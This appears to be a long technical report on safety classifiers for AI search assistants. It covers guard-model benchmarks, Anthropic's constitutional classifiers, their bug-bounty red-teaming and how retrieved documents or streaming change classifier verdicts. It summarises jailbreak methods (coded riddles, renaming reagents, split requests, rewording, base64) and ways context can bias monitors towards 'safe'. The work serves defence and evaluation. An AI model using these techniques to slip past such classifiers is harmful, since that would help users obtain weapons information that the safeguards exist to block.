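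Some of the 14 categories depend on facts outside the answer. Under Meta's policy, a statement is defamatory only if it is false, and whether a passage infringes intellectual property depends on who owns it. Meta recommends more complex systems where these categories matter a great deal. The weapons category depends much less on outside facts, so it suits a content-only classifier better.

### Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label

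A guard model with only two labels, "safe" and "unsafe", must assign one of them even to content that reasonable operators would label differently. Alibaba's Qwen Team added a third label, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on the context or the operator's policy. An operator can treat controversial answers as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode). A search assistant for schoolchildren might use strict mode, and one for historians loose mode.

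The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) explains that human annotators and synthetic data had supplied few controversial examples, so the team derived the "controversial" label from disagreements between models. The team split its training data of more than 1.19 million examples into two halves. It trained a strict model and a permissive model on one half by varying the proportions of safe and unsafe examples. Both models then labelled the other half, and any example they disagreed on was labelled controversial. The rest kept the label the models had agreed on. The team then swapped the halves and repeated the process, and finally used a larger model to correct labelling errors.

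The Qwen Team observes that extra safe examples make a model more permissive, but then contradicts this by describing the strict model as the one trained with extra safe examples. The method works either way, because it needs only a strict model and a permissive one. But the label marks examples that two versions of a model classify differently, and these may not be the examples people disagree about.

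The third label matters less for classifying responses than for classifying prompts. Switching the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard from strict to loose mode raised its score on one set of user prompts from 68.9 to 82.8 and lowered it on another from 91.4 to 76.0. On most sets of responses, the score changed by less than two points. The Qwen Team suggests that benchmark designers disagree more about risky questions than about risky answers, since some let a borderline question through and rely on the model to answer it safely.

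### What the benchmark scores measure

These scores are F1 scores, which combine two rates. Recall is another name for the true-positive rate, and precision is the share of flagged answers that are hazardous. With TP for true positives, FP for false positives and FN for false negatives,

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

The formula leaves out the true negatives, so the score depends heavily on how many harmless answers a test contains. The invented classifier in the earlier example, which judged 100 hazardous and 9,900 harmless answers, has an F1 of 26%. If the test had only 100 harmless answers, the same classifier would have 5 false positives instead of 495, and its F1 would be 92%.

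The Qwen Team tested guard models on seven sets of English responses. The table gives each model's F1, in per cent, on three of these sets and its average over all seven. SafeRLHF is a safety dataset on which every model did poorly. XSTest checks for exaggerated caution. The reasoning traces are the long, informal working-out that some models produce before they answer.

| Guard model | SafeRLHF | XSTest | Reasoning traces | Average of seven |
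|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | 70.5 | 92.1 | 84.0 | 83.6 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, loose | 64.2 | 93.7 | 83.3 | 82.4 |
| WildGuard 7B | 64.2 | 94.7 | 71.4 | 79.9 |
| NemoGuard 8B | 57.6 | 86.2 | 77.9 | 78.1 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen 7B | 63.3 | 63.4 | 81.1 | 74.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 45.2 | 89.8 | 72.0 | 70.7 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 42.5 | 88.9 | 59.3 | 67.5 |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 52.6 | 83.0 | 68.0 | 65.9 |

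The Qwen Team reports an average of 83.9 for its own model by choosing the better mode for each test. The table averages each mode separately, which shrinks the lead over WildGuard only slightly. The Qwen Team had an advantage on the reasoning traces because it collected similar text for training. None of the seven test sets consists of cited answers. The reasoning traces are the closest to cited answers in length and untidiness, and Llama Guard 4 did much worse on them than its predecessor.

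Kang and colleagues also found that newer versions of a guard model were not always better. They wrote test cases from more than 150 policy documents in eight fields, pairing unsafe examples with safe ones on the same topic. F1 on rules for messaging and posting platforms rose from 33 with the first Llama Guard to 62 with the fourth. F1 on rules drawn from the EU's AI Act rose from 13 with the first version to 48 with the second, then fell to 37 with the third and 5 with the fourth. An operator who replaces a guard model with its successor can therefore lose protection in some areas while gaining it in others.

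Much of the difference between guard models' test scores comes from how closely each model's policy matches the test's. In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) gathered 32,460 examples from nine datasets and relabelled them under a single list of 15 harms. Three commercial language models gave identical labels to 20,133 of them, and people decided the rest. As released, Llama Guard 3 8B correctly classified 70.0% of the test examples as safe or unsafe, Qwen3Guard 8B 76.1% and ShieldGemma 9B 63.7%. After training on other examples from the same collection, all three scored between 88% and 89%.

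Before the extra training, the models were poor at naming which of the 15 harms an example involved. Averaged over the harms, Llama Guard 3's F1 was 3.9% and ShieldGemma's was 40.8%. Mo and colleagues attribute the low scores to the difficulty of adapting a guard model to a new list without training. Naming the harm is harder than deciding whether an answer is safe, but an operator who writes a new policy into the prompt at run time should still test whether the model follows it.

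Even after extra training, the guard models did much worse on unfamiliar datasets. Mo and colleagues trained them on seven of the nine datasets and held back the other two. Qwen3Guard 8B's F1 for unsafe examples was 91.3% on the familiar datasets and 36.9% on the held-back ones, while Llama Guard 3 8B's was 90.5% and 66.1%. Part of the drop may be due to a different proportion of unsafe examples in the held-back datasets. The collection draws on chat, moderation and agent datasets, so a search assistant's cited answers would also be unfamiliar, and a guard model trained on this collection could do worse on them too.

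Mo and colleagues also built RouteGuard, in which a router sends each conversation to one or more of five specialist classifiers. Its largest version was barely better than a single fine-tuned guard model at separating safe from unsafe conversations, with an F1 of 91.5% on data similar to its training data and 66.3% on two datasets held out of training. It was better than the single model at identifying the type of harm. An operator can also add a specialist without retraining the existing ones. That specialist could be one for cited answers, but the specialists that Mo and colleagues tested each covered a type of harm rather than a type of text.

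### How written rules become training data

Anthropic's approach starts with a constitution, a list of rules in ordinary language. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) gives examples from a constitution about chemical weapons. It permits explaining high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals, and it forbids help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals or scaling up their production. The permitted list is meant to prevent false alarms, since a classifier trained only on forbidden chemistry might flag chemistry in general.

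A language model that was not trained to refuse requests then writes questions that cover both lists, along with harmful and harmless answers to each question. Another model removes any refusals. Sharma and colleagues create more examples by translating and paraphrasing these, varying the surrounding instructions and wrapping them in known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. They also have a model invent new jailbreaks. They add large pools of harmless text from external contractors so that the classifiers learn what ordinary traffic looks like.

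They use these examples to train two classifiers, one for the user's input and one for the model's output. The output classifier scores the answer as the model writes it and can stop the answer midway. When new dangers appear, Anthropic can rewrite the constitution and generate fresh data. In Sharma and colleagues' experiments, larger classifiers, more training data and more kinds of alteration generally improved detection.

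To set the thresholds, Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of values for the two classifiers. They kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks while staying within three limits on false alarms:

- at most 0.5 percentage points more than an unguarded model on longer conversations from WildChat, a collection of real exchanges with chatbots
- at most 5% on single questions from WildChat
- at most 5 percentage points more than an unguarded model on OR-Bench, a test of unnecessary refusals

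All three limits apply to chat. The difference between Llama Guard 3's results on chat and search suggests that the same thresholds could produce a very different false-positive rate on cited answers. An operator could add harmless cited answers to the training pools and set a fourth limit for them.

### The 2025 red-teaming

Sharma and colleagues tested the system mainly through a bug bounty, which offered outsiders money to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly all the questions in a field. Making a weapon takes many steps, so a method that yields one answer is much less useful than one that yields them all.

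Anthropic invited 405 people, about 183 of whom actively participated, and gave them ten forbidden CBRN questions. Participants knew how the system worked and could earn up to $15,000. For each question, a language model listed key facts from the answers of a model without safeguards. A participant's answer counted as a success if it earned at least half the score of an average unguarded answer. Participants could usually resubmit once after learning which answers had passed, which is more help than a real attacker would get.

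After an estimated 4,720 hours of work (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), none of the 113 reports answered all ten questions at that standard, and nine answered more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report answered more than five. The successful participants mostly reworded questions until they sounded harmless, or produced answers so long that they matched many of the listed facts. Sharma and colleagues therefore think many high-scoring answers were less useful than their scores imply.

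This prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it safer than a system a company would want to sell. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a later summary by Anthropic, mentions one universal jailbreak from a bug bounty, whereas Sharma and colleagues report none. Anthropic doesn't specify which round of testing this was, so the two accounts may describe different rounds.

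Sharma and colleagues reran a random tenth of the participants' prompts with different layers of protection. The attack success rates were:

| Protection | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Model without safety training | about 16% |
| Model with safety training | about 14% |
| Safety training and input classifier | 2% |
| Safety training, input classifier and output classifier | 0.5% |

The rate without safety training is low because participants had often reworded the questions so much that the answers contained little of the forbidden information.

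The input classifier accounts for most of the improvement, but the order of the layers exaggerates its importance. The output classifier came last, so it could stop only attacks that had passed the input classifier, and it stopped about three quarters of those. In a separate test on new kinds of jailbreaks, the output classifiers performed better than the input classifiers.

This matters for search because an input classifier cannot help when the question is as innocent as the student's. The 0.5% figure does not cover such questions, because every prompt in the test came from someone trying to obtain forbidden information.

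Sharma and colleagues also roughly estimated how much the safeguards would hinder a real weapons project. They assumed that an attacker gets a detailed answer for 60% of the steps and partial information for the rest. For a project of ten independent steps, the chance of getting detailed answers to all of them would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. They present this as an illustration. It fits a search assistant less well, because a user who is refused at one step may already have links to pages that cover it. They say that they tested only a chatbot with preset questions, and that robustness in other settings remains an open question.

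Sharma and colleagues designed the second system in the 2025 work for actual use. They trained smaller classifiers with a constitution about chemical weapons, a longer list of permitted topics and new thresholds. The classifiers reduced the success rate of a set of automated jailbreaks from 86% to below 5%. The starting rate was much higher than the 14% in the bug-bounty sample because most of these jailbreaks had already worked on a model without safeguards. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. They increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points on ordinary traffic, and by more on questions about chemistry.

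### The 2026 cascade

The next version addressed both the computing overhead and two new kinds of attack, in which users scattered a forbidden request through harmless text or had the model answer in coded language. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, describes a system that evaluates the question and answer together in two stages. A lightweight classifier checks all the traffic, and a second classifier, which uses more computation, checks only what the first one flags. Many false alarms are acceptable at the first stage because a flag there leads to a second check rather than a refusal.

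In the final version, the first stage is a probe. It multiplies each of the answering model's activations by a learned weight and adds up the results, which takes little computation because the model has already produced the activations. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for running even the much smaller Gemma 3 4B as a separate classifier.

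In a month of tests on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combined the two scores:

z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

Each z is a logit, a score that can be any positive or negative number, and higher scores indicate greater danger. Suppose a chemistry student's question and its answer score 2 on the probe and −4 on the second classifier. The final score is 1.1 − 1.8 = −0.7, so the exchange would pass if the threshold were 0. Overall, the system flagged 0.05% of queries, so fewer than one in a hundred escalated exchanges would have ended in a refusal.

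Cunningham and colleagues kept the probe's score in the final verdict because the probe and the external classifier tend to make different mistakes. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the two together let through fewer attacks than either alone. The probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the external classifiers, but the second stage can overrule some of those flags.

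The probe also makes it less clear that the system ignores where an answer's information came from. A model's activations depend on everything in its context, including any retrieved passages and the names of the sites they came from. The probe could score the same answer to the same question differently depending on its sources. Cunningham and colleagues did not test for this. An operator could do so by keeping the question and answer fixed, changing the source labels in the context and comparing the probe's scores.

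The researchers compared four systems: their own version of the 2025 design, a single exchange classifier, a two-stage cascade without a probe, and the final system. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Computing cost relative to the 2025 design | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Share of production queries refused |
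|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 100% | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 150% | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5% | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

The savings in compute are large and clear. The vulnerability rates are much less certain because they rest on 13, 2, 5 and 1 discoveries respectively. If the attempts were independent, one discovery in 198,000 attempts is consistent with a true rate from about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand, a range that includes the rate for the 2025 design. The tests also differed in some of the questions, the prize money and the Claude model under attack. No participant found a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,736 hours. Experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, with considerable effort and automated tools.

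OpenAI also uses a two-stage design, described in its 2025 system cards for GPT-5 and ChatGPT agent, a product that can browse the web (cited by Cunningham and colleagues). A fast classifier first checks whether the content is about biology. If it is, a second classifier that uses more compute examines it. A topic filter of this kind would escalate far more harmless material than one trained to recognise attacks, since most questions about biology are innocent.

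### Why the refusal rates differ

The 2025 design has two reported refusal rates, 0.38% and 0.073%. Sharma and colleagues measured the larger one on 5,000 conversations chosen at random from Claude's ordinary traffic. The system refused 0.38 percentage points more of them with classifiers than without, or about 19 more conversations. These classifiers covered chemical weapons and guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

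The smaller figure is the share of production queries that a later version of the same design refused. Cunningham and colleagues trained this version with a constitution covering all CBRN weapons, used it to guard Claude Sonnet 3.7, and set its thresholds to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. Their comparison uses production rates from the first week after each system's deployment. The two figures therefore differ in what they count and in the period, constitution, thresholds and model. The constitution alone can make a large difference. When Sharma and colleagues applied their improved method to the broader CBRN rules, the false-positive rate on production traffic was about 1.74%.

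The apparent improvement depends on the baseline. Anthropic describes the final system's 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop, which is correct relative to 0.38%. The drop is about 32% relative to the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues measured themselves. The final system also refused slightly more often than the exchange classifier and the two-stage cascade.

Anthropic also calls 0.05% the refusal rate "on harmless queries", but Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all queries that the system refused. It is therefore not a false-positive rate, although the false-positive rate cannot be much above 0.05% if nearly all the traffic was harmless.

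Claude can search the web, so this traffic probably included some cited answers, but Cunningham and colleagues give no separate figure for them. The refusal rate for cited answers could be higher than the overall rate. For example, if 5% of queries led to cited answers and the system refused 0.2% of those and 0.042% of everything else, the overall rate would still be 0.05%.

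## Showing the classifier the question or the retrieved documents

The output classifier in Anthropic's 2025 design read only the answer, but the newer versions also read the question. The operator of a search assistant could also show the classifier the retrieved documents. Each addition can help the classifier understand the answer, but it can also distract it or reveal where the content came from.

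In the table, x is the question with any earlier conversation, y is the answer and D is the retrieved documents.

| What the classifier reads | Verdict depends on | Provenance-blind? |
|---|---|---|
| The answer | y | Yes, except for sources that the answer names |
| The answer and the conversation | x, y | Yes by definition, but the user can describe the source |
| The answer, the conversation and the documents | x, y, D | Not guaranteed |
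| The answering model's activations (a probe) | x, y, D | Not guaranteed |

### The answer alone

An output-only classifier can misjudge an answer whose meaning depends on the question. Suppose the student asks whether one step of the attackers' method would also work at room temperature, and the assistant replies, "Yes, but more slowly." The reply could help a poisoner, but a classifier can't detect that from those words alone.

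Attackers can produce such answers on purpose. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with a riddle in which hydrogen is "sun's fire", salt is "sea's gift" and hydrochloric acid is "winter's breath". The user asks how to capture winter's breath, and the model answers in the same terms. In actual attacks, people had the model call reagents "food flavorings". A classifier can recognise some other disguises without any context, such as text in base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits.

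Disguises can also make the answers worse. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science problems. Under two attacks that split up the request and disguised the output, it scored 32.3% and 49%. Neither attack used a disguise that can't be decoded without the question, so these figures don't show how much accuracy an attacker would lose with a riddle.

In a search assistant, an answer's meaning can also depend on a retrieved document. "Follow the second source, but leave out the drying step" contains nothing hazardous, yet it could fix an error in a dangerous procedure on the cited page. Even a classifier that is shown the question might miss this if it isn't shown the page.

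### The answer with the conversation

The exchange classifier first assesses the question by itself, then reads the answer alongside the question, in batches of tokens as the model writes. Cunningham and colleagues compared this classifier with their version of the 2025 design. Red-teamers tried to get past both systems with eight forbidden CBRN questions. At the thresholds used, each system refused 0.1% of WildChat.

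The red-teamers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in about 695,000 queries to the older design, and two in about 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier. The exchange classifier's rate per query was therefore slightly less than half the older design's. Four of the 13 attacks worked on all eight questions, and red-teamers reported spending an average of 27 hours on each of these four. One of the two attacks on the exchange classifier also worked on all eight questions and took 100 hours.

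These counts are too small to show that the exchange classifier is more robust. If both systems were equally easy to break and attempts were independent, two or fewer of the 15 discoveries would involve the exchange classifier about a quarter of the time.

The systems also guarded different models. The older design guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, and the exchange classifier guarded Claude Opus 4. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this matters much, because earlier work found that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers. The difference in classifier size is a bigger problem. The older design used a small internal model to classify answers, while the exchange classifier was a larger model, a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 3.5, which is why the new system needed about 50% more computation. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of seeing the question from the benefit of using a larger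 model.

The riddle is a clearer reason to show the classifier the question, since no output-only classifier could reliably decode it. But the experiment did not cover innocent questions, and its results have no separate figures for retrieved material. When a search assistant gives a hazardous answer to an innocent question, showing the classifier the question may make the answer look safer.

An experiment by Nawal and colleagues suggests that this effect could be large. Llama Guard 3 flagged far fewer retrieved pages when a neutral instruction to summarise replaced the harmful request. If classifiers treat finished answers similarly, an exchange classifier might pass a method for making sarin because the student's question was about history. An operator could also run an output-only classifier and withhold any answer that either classifier flags. Cunningham and colleagues suggest combining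 the two but tested the exchange classifier without an output-only one.

An exchange classifier scores the answer together with the question, but it still has no record of where the answer's content came from. A user can put a claim about the source into the question, such as "this is from a government website", and that claim might affect the score. An operator can test for this by adding false source claims to questions and checking whether the scores change.

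### The answer with the retrieved documents

An operator could unintentionally show the classifier the documents by passing the answering model's full input to a guard model as the user's message. The guard model would then receive the documents as if the user had written them. *AgentDoG* (2026), which presents a guard model for AI agents, used a similar arrangement to test ordinary guard models. It paired each message from the user or the agent's environment with the agent's response and had those models judge the pair.

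Removing the documents' titles and web addresses would not completely hide the source of each part of the answer. The classifier could still compare the answer with the passages and tell what the model copied from what it added.

*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether harmless documents change a guard model's verdict on the same answer. The researchers collected 6,795 harmful questions from seven published sets and used a standard keyword method to retrieve five Wikipedia passages for each. Eight language models then wrote 54,179 answers from the questions and passages.

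Five guard models judged the answers: Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4, and OpenAI's open models GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B. The last two are general-purpose models, which the researchers prompted to act as guards. Each guard model judged every answer twice, once with the question alone and once with the question and passages. A robust guard model would satisfy

g(x, y) = g(x_RAG, y)

for every question x and answer y, where x_RAG is the question joined with its passages. The flip rate is the share of answers for which the two verdicts differ. A flip is negative if a correct verdict becomes wrong, and positive if a wrong one becomes correct. The flip rate measures consistency rather than accuracy, so a guard model that always answered "safe" would have a perfect score of zero.

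On average, 8.4% of the verdicts flipped. Rates for individual guard models ranged from about 5% to 15%, and GPT-oss-20B had the highest. To find out how many flips were errors, the researchers checked 150 by hand, 30 for each guard model, and judged 64% of them negative. They also checked 50 flips on answers to harmless questions, 10 for each guard model. The table shows the share that were negative.

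| Guard model | Harmful questions (30 flips each) | Harmless questions (10 flips each) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2 | 57% | 90% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 33% | 80% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 80% | 70% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 73% | 40% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 77% | 30% |

The samples are too small to rank the guard models, but for Llama Guard 3, adding the documents corrected more of the sampled verdicts on harmful questions than it made wrong. If the averages hold for all the answers, about 5.4% of verdicts changed from right to wrong and 3.0% from wrong to right. Accuracy would then fall by about 2.4 percentage points, which is much less than the flip rate.

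She and colleagues treat the Wikipedia passages as harmless. Nearly all of them probably are, since An and colleagues, whose retrieval method the study followed, found few harmful answers in the documents they retrieved. The study therefore doesn't show what happens when a retrieved page contains the dangerous method and the answer repeats it. A guard model might be more likely to flag the answer because it sees the method twice, or more likely to pass it because it sees that the method came from an encyclopaedia.

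### Number and relevance of the documents

She and colleagues kept the answers fixed and varied the number of passages given to the guard models from one to ten. A single passage caused most of the flips. GPT-oss-20B's flip rate rose from 12.4% with one passage to 15.5% with eight, then fell slightly with ten. For the other guard models, extra passages added only 0.7 to 1.5 percentage points.

Replacing the relevant passages with random ones lowered the flip rate by 1.4 to 2.6 points for four of the five guard models, all except GPT-oss-120B. The researchers suggest that related material is harder to ignore. Switching to a retriever that matches passages by meaning instead of keywords also lowered the rate for four of the five, but many flips remained.

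Even one irrelevant passage caused many flips, so the content of the passages may not be the main cause. The template that joined the passages to the question also added an instruction to use only the model's own knowledge and the documents. No experiment used this instruction without passages, so the results can't show how many flips the change in format alone caused.

The number of flips also depended on the answering model. Answers from Gemma-7B produced the fewest flips with Llama Guard 2 and 4 but the most with GPT-oss-20B. Operators therefore can't assume that a guard model will be equally consistent with a different assistant. They can easily measure the flip rate on their own assistant's answers because this requires no labels, but someone has to read the answers to find out which flips are errors.

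### The pull towards "safe"

She and colleagues found what they call a benign-context bias, in which harmless text makes a guard model more likely to judge something safe. The evidence comes from separate tests in which the guard models judged questions instead of answers. On the harmful questions, 10.9% of verdicts flipped, and in 72% of those flips a guard model passed a question it had previously flagged. On 1,569 harmless questions, about 14% of verdicts flipped, and 67% of those flips corrected false alarms.

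With both kinds of question, roughly 70% of the flips were towards "safe". The researchers suggest that guard models may associate encyclopaedic text with harmlessness, or may default to "safe" when extra material makes them uncertain.

The evidence is much weaker for output classifiers. Of the 200 flips on answers that She and colleagues checked by hand, only 107 went from "unsafe" to "safe", and the other 93 (46.5%) went from "safe" to "unsafe". They interpret the negative flips on answers as harmful content that the guard models had caught before and now missed. This can't be true of all the flips they checked, because they judged 127 of them negative and only 107 went towards "safe". At least 20 of the negative flips were therefore new false alarms.

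If documents always lowered the score, an operator could compensate by lowering the threshold. When documents raise some scores and lower others, lowering the threshold catches more of the missed hazards but adds false alarms. She et al. did not measure how confident the guard models were before the documents changed their verdicts. If most of the changed verdicts involve answers near the threshold, the operator could send those answers for a second check.

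She and colleagues also tried two simple remedies. Having GPT-oss-120B reason at length before its verdict lowered its flip rate on answers by about 1.5 percentage points but required much more computation. They left GPT-oss-20B out of that comparison because it ran out of tokens before reaching a verdict in about 20% of cases. Revising the prompt to tell the guard models to ignore any retrieved passages lowered the flip rate on answers by a limited amount for all five. On questions, a similar prompt lowered the flip rate for three guard models, but a larger share of the remaining flips were negative for four of the five.

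### When context helps and when it distracts

The two studies added different kinds of context, which may explain why their results seem to disagree. Cunningham and colleagues showed the classifier the question and found fewer vulnerabilities. A question is short and can explain what an answer means, as with the riddle. She and colleagues added Wikipedia passages, which introduced more errors than they corrected. Most of those passages had nothing to do with whether the answer was harmful.

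Guard models also learn from question-answer pairs, and most have had little training on answers accompanied by documents. Lack of training can't be the full explanation, however, because Anthropic's exchange classifier wasn't specially trained for its role. Cunningham and colleagues took the classifier they had trained for questions and applied it to whole exchanges.

Chen, Wu and Hu (2026), in *LongGuard*, found that extra text can make a guard model miss harmful content. They placed short harmful and harmless texts inside clean Wikipedia text and increased the total length from about 250 words to about 32,000. Across 15 guard models and settings, the share of harmful texts flagged fell by an average of 50 percentage points. The share of harmless texts passed fell by only about one point.

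When the harmful text was repeated to reach the same lengths, the share of harmful texts flagged fell from 85% to 68%, compared with a fall from 76% to 25% when the harmful text was surrounded by Wikipedia text. Most of the loss therefore came from diluting the harmful text with harmless text rather than from length.

They then examined attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the text contributes to the model's next output. In six guard models, attention on the harmful text fell by a factor of three to five as the surrounding text grew, and the difference between the scores for "unsafe" and "safe" shrank too. At the longer lengths, hiding the Wikipedia text from the guard models raised the share of harmful texts flagged from 47.8% to 70.2%. Keeping the same amount of random Wikipedia text instead lowered it to 24.0%.

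In these tests, the harmless text was part of what the guard model had to judge. In the tests by She and colleagues, the passages were in the user's message and the guard model was instructed to judge only the answer. This separation may explain why the documents did less damage, although they were also much shorter than the longest texts in *LongGuard*. An operator who shows the documents to a classifier should probably keep them clearly separate from the answer.

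The studies also differ on the effect of relevant context. Chen, Wu and Hu found that guard models flagged slightly more harmful texts when the surrounding text was on the same topic, while She and colleagues found that relevant passages caused more flips than random ones. Both findings could be true if text about a dangerous subject makes a guard model more likely to answer "unsafe". The model would then catch more harmful texts and raise more false alarms, and the flip rate counts both changes. Neither study tested this explanation.

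### Guard models trained on retrieved text

Some guard models are trained on retrieved documents, but mainly to check accuracy. *Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of guard models from IBM. For retrieval, the models check whether the documents are relevant to the question, whether they support the answer, and whether the answer addresses the question. They check the question or the answer for harm separately. In the first round of annotation for the training data, people labelled 7,000 questions and answers, all from ordinary chat, as safe or unsafe.

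IBM's product documentation also separates harm checks, which cover questions, answers and conversations, from retrieval checks, which cover relevance and support. Llama Guard 3's training included search answers, but its input has no separate place for retrieved documents.

Guard models for AI agents come closer to judging harm in light of the retrieved documents. An agent's record contains the user's request and each action with its output, which can include search results. *StepGuard* (2026) describes a guard model that reads this record and judges separately whether the record contains a source of risk and whether the agent behaved unsafely. An agent that encounters a risk and handles it correctly counts as safe.

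The same distinction would suit a search assistant. If the assistant reads a page with the method for making sarin but leaves the method out of its answer, the classifier should record the page as dangerous but pass the answer. A classifier without this distinction might block the answer because of the page. But agent guards also judge actions such as harmful tool calls, so good results on agents would not show that these guards judge quotations well.

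Training a model as a guard may also make it less sensitive to surrounding text. GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B, a guard model built on GPT-oss-20B, lost 15 percentage points in the *LongGuard* tests, the smallest loss of any model. GPT-oss-20B itself was the least consistent judge of answers in the study by She and colleagues. The tests were different, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Researchers could use RAG-Safety-Bench, the set of harmful questions that Wikipedia can answer, to gather the missing evidence on dangerous pages. For each question, Indira Saravanan and Fraser recorded the passage that answers it and a summary of the expected harmful answer. Researchers could show a guard model the same answer with the dangerous page, with a harmless page on the same topic, and with no page, then compare the verdicts. They would still need people to label the answers, because an answer can match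 the facts in the expected one without being harmful.

### Can a probe be provenance-blind?

A probe reads activations that the retrieved documents have already shaped, so it may respond to the source even if the operator gives it no source information. This is an inference from how probes work, not a test result.

At each token t of the answer, the probe computes

z_t = W · ψ_t + b

where ψ_t is the list of the answering model's activations at that token, and W and b are the weights and constant learned in training. Suppose the operator replaces an anonymous forum's name with a government website's, and keeps the question and answer the same. The activations may change from ψ_t to ψ′_t, which would change the score by

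W · (ψ′_t − ψ_t).

The probe is provenance-blind only if this change never alters the verdict. That could happen if training gave little weight to the activations that reflect the source, but the formula doesn't ensure it. Retrieved documents clearly affect activations, because they change what the model writes. Whether they also change the probe's score for a fixed answer is an open question.

In Anthropic's two-stage system, such a change could matter more than the probe's share of the final score suggests. If a respectable source lowered the probe's score below the first threshold, a hazardous answer would never reach the second classifier.

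An operator could train the probe on identical answers with different sources and penalise any difference in its scores. It could also run the finished answer through the model again without the documents and apply the probe to the new activations. This would remove the documents' influence, but the extra run would cancel much of the saving that makes probes attractive, and the check could not begin until the answer was finished.

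For agents, sensitivity to context can be an advantage. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) proposes scoring an agent's whole record from the model's internal states, because an action's safety can depend on the request and on what earlier tools returned. A probe trained this way would likely respond to retrieved text, so an operator who wanted to check answers without regard to where their content came from would have to test the probe again before using it.

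## Classifying long cited answers while they are being written

Most assistants show an answer while the model is still writing it, so a classifier that waits for the finished text can't block harmful content before the user sees it. Streaming classification scores the answer as it grows, usually token by token, so that the system can stop it partway. If the classifier flags harmful text late, the system can delete it from the screen, but the user may already have read or copied it. Stopping too early keeps the user from seeing the rest of an answer that would have turned out harmless.

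The classifier usually learns from labels for whole answers, but it has to classify an answer after seeing only part of it. Cited answers make this harder because they are long, and because the words that explain a passage, such as a citation or disclaimer, may come after it.

### Delay and exposure

An operator can hold back the whole answer until the classifier has checked it (full buffering), check it in chunks, or score every token. As an invented example, suppose that a model writes 50 tokens per second and a hazardous passage begins at token 400 of a 1,000-token answer. The table assumes that the first chunk check to cover any part of the passage detects the hazard.

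| Method | Wait for the first words | Hazardous tokens shown |
|---|---|---|
| Full buffering | 20 seconds plus the check | None |
| 32-token chunks, held until checked | 0.64 seconds plus the check | None |
| 32-token chunks, shown and then checked | None | 17, plus those written during the check |
| Every token scored as it appears | None | As many as the classifier needs to recognise the hazard |

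Full buffering is the safest method, but it is the hardest to get adopted because users see nothing until the whole answer has been written and checked. Sharma and colleagues say that a safeguard a company can deploy must, among other things, let the first word appear quickly and the rest follow continuously.

Chunk checks work with any guard model, but they can require a lot of computation. If the guard model checks an answer every 32 tokens and rereads everything written so far each time, it reads about 17,000 tokens to cover a 1,000-token answer and about 397,000 to cover a 5,000-token report. The Qwen Team timed this method, also with 32-token chunks, against Qwen3Guard-Stream, a version of its guard model that scores each new token without rereading the earlier ones. The streaming version's processing time grew almost in proportion to the length of the answer, while the processing time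 for chunk checks grew much faster. An operator can avoid much of the rereading by storing the classifier's intermediate results.

A classifier trained on complete answers also makes more mistakes on fragments. In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) trained several classifiers on complete chat answers, then ran them after every token on the text so far. They counted an answer as harmful once the number of harmful verdicts reached a preset limit. The false-positive rate rose from 6.7% on complete answers to 36.8% for a classifier with 7 billion parameters, and from 1.9% to 20.8% for one with 1.5 billion. Every extra verdict is another chance of a false alarm, and a classifier trained only on complete answers may misclassify an unfinished one.

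One compromise is to display the text slightly after the classifier scores it. If the display lags by 64 tokens, the user waits 1.3 seconds at the start, and the classifier has 64 tokens to detect hazardous content before any of it appears.

How much of a flagged answer the user sees also depends on the software that stops the output. During the bug bounty for Anthropic's first constitutional classifiers, one participant appeared to have found a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues traced the result to a deployment fault that let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged the answer. That is roughly 100 English words, enough for several steps of a procedure. Operators also have to measure what reaches the user's screen, because the classifier had worked and a test of its verdicts alone would have missed the fault.

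### When the citation comes after the passage

Writers often put the source last. A search assistant might quote two sentences in which a sect leader calls for murder, then add that a court relied on those words to convict him. A streaming classifier has to score the quotation before the assistant has written the part about the court.

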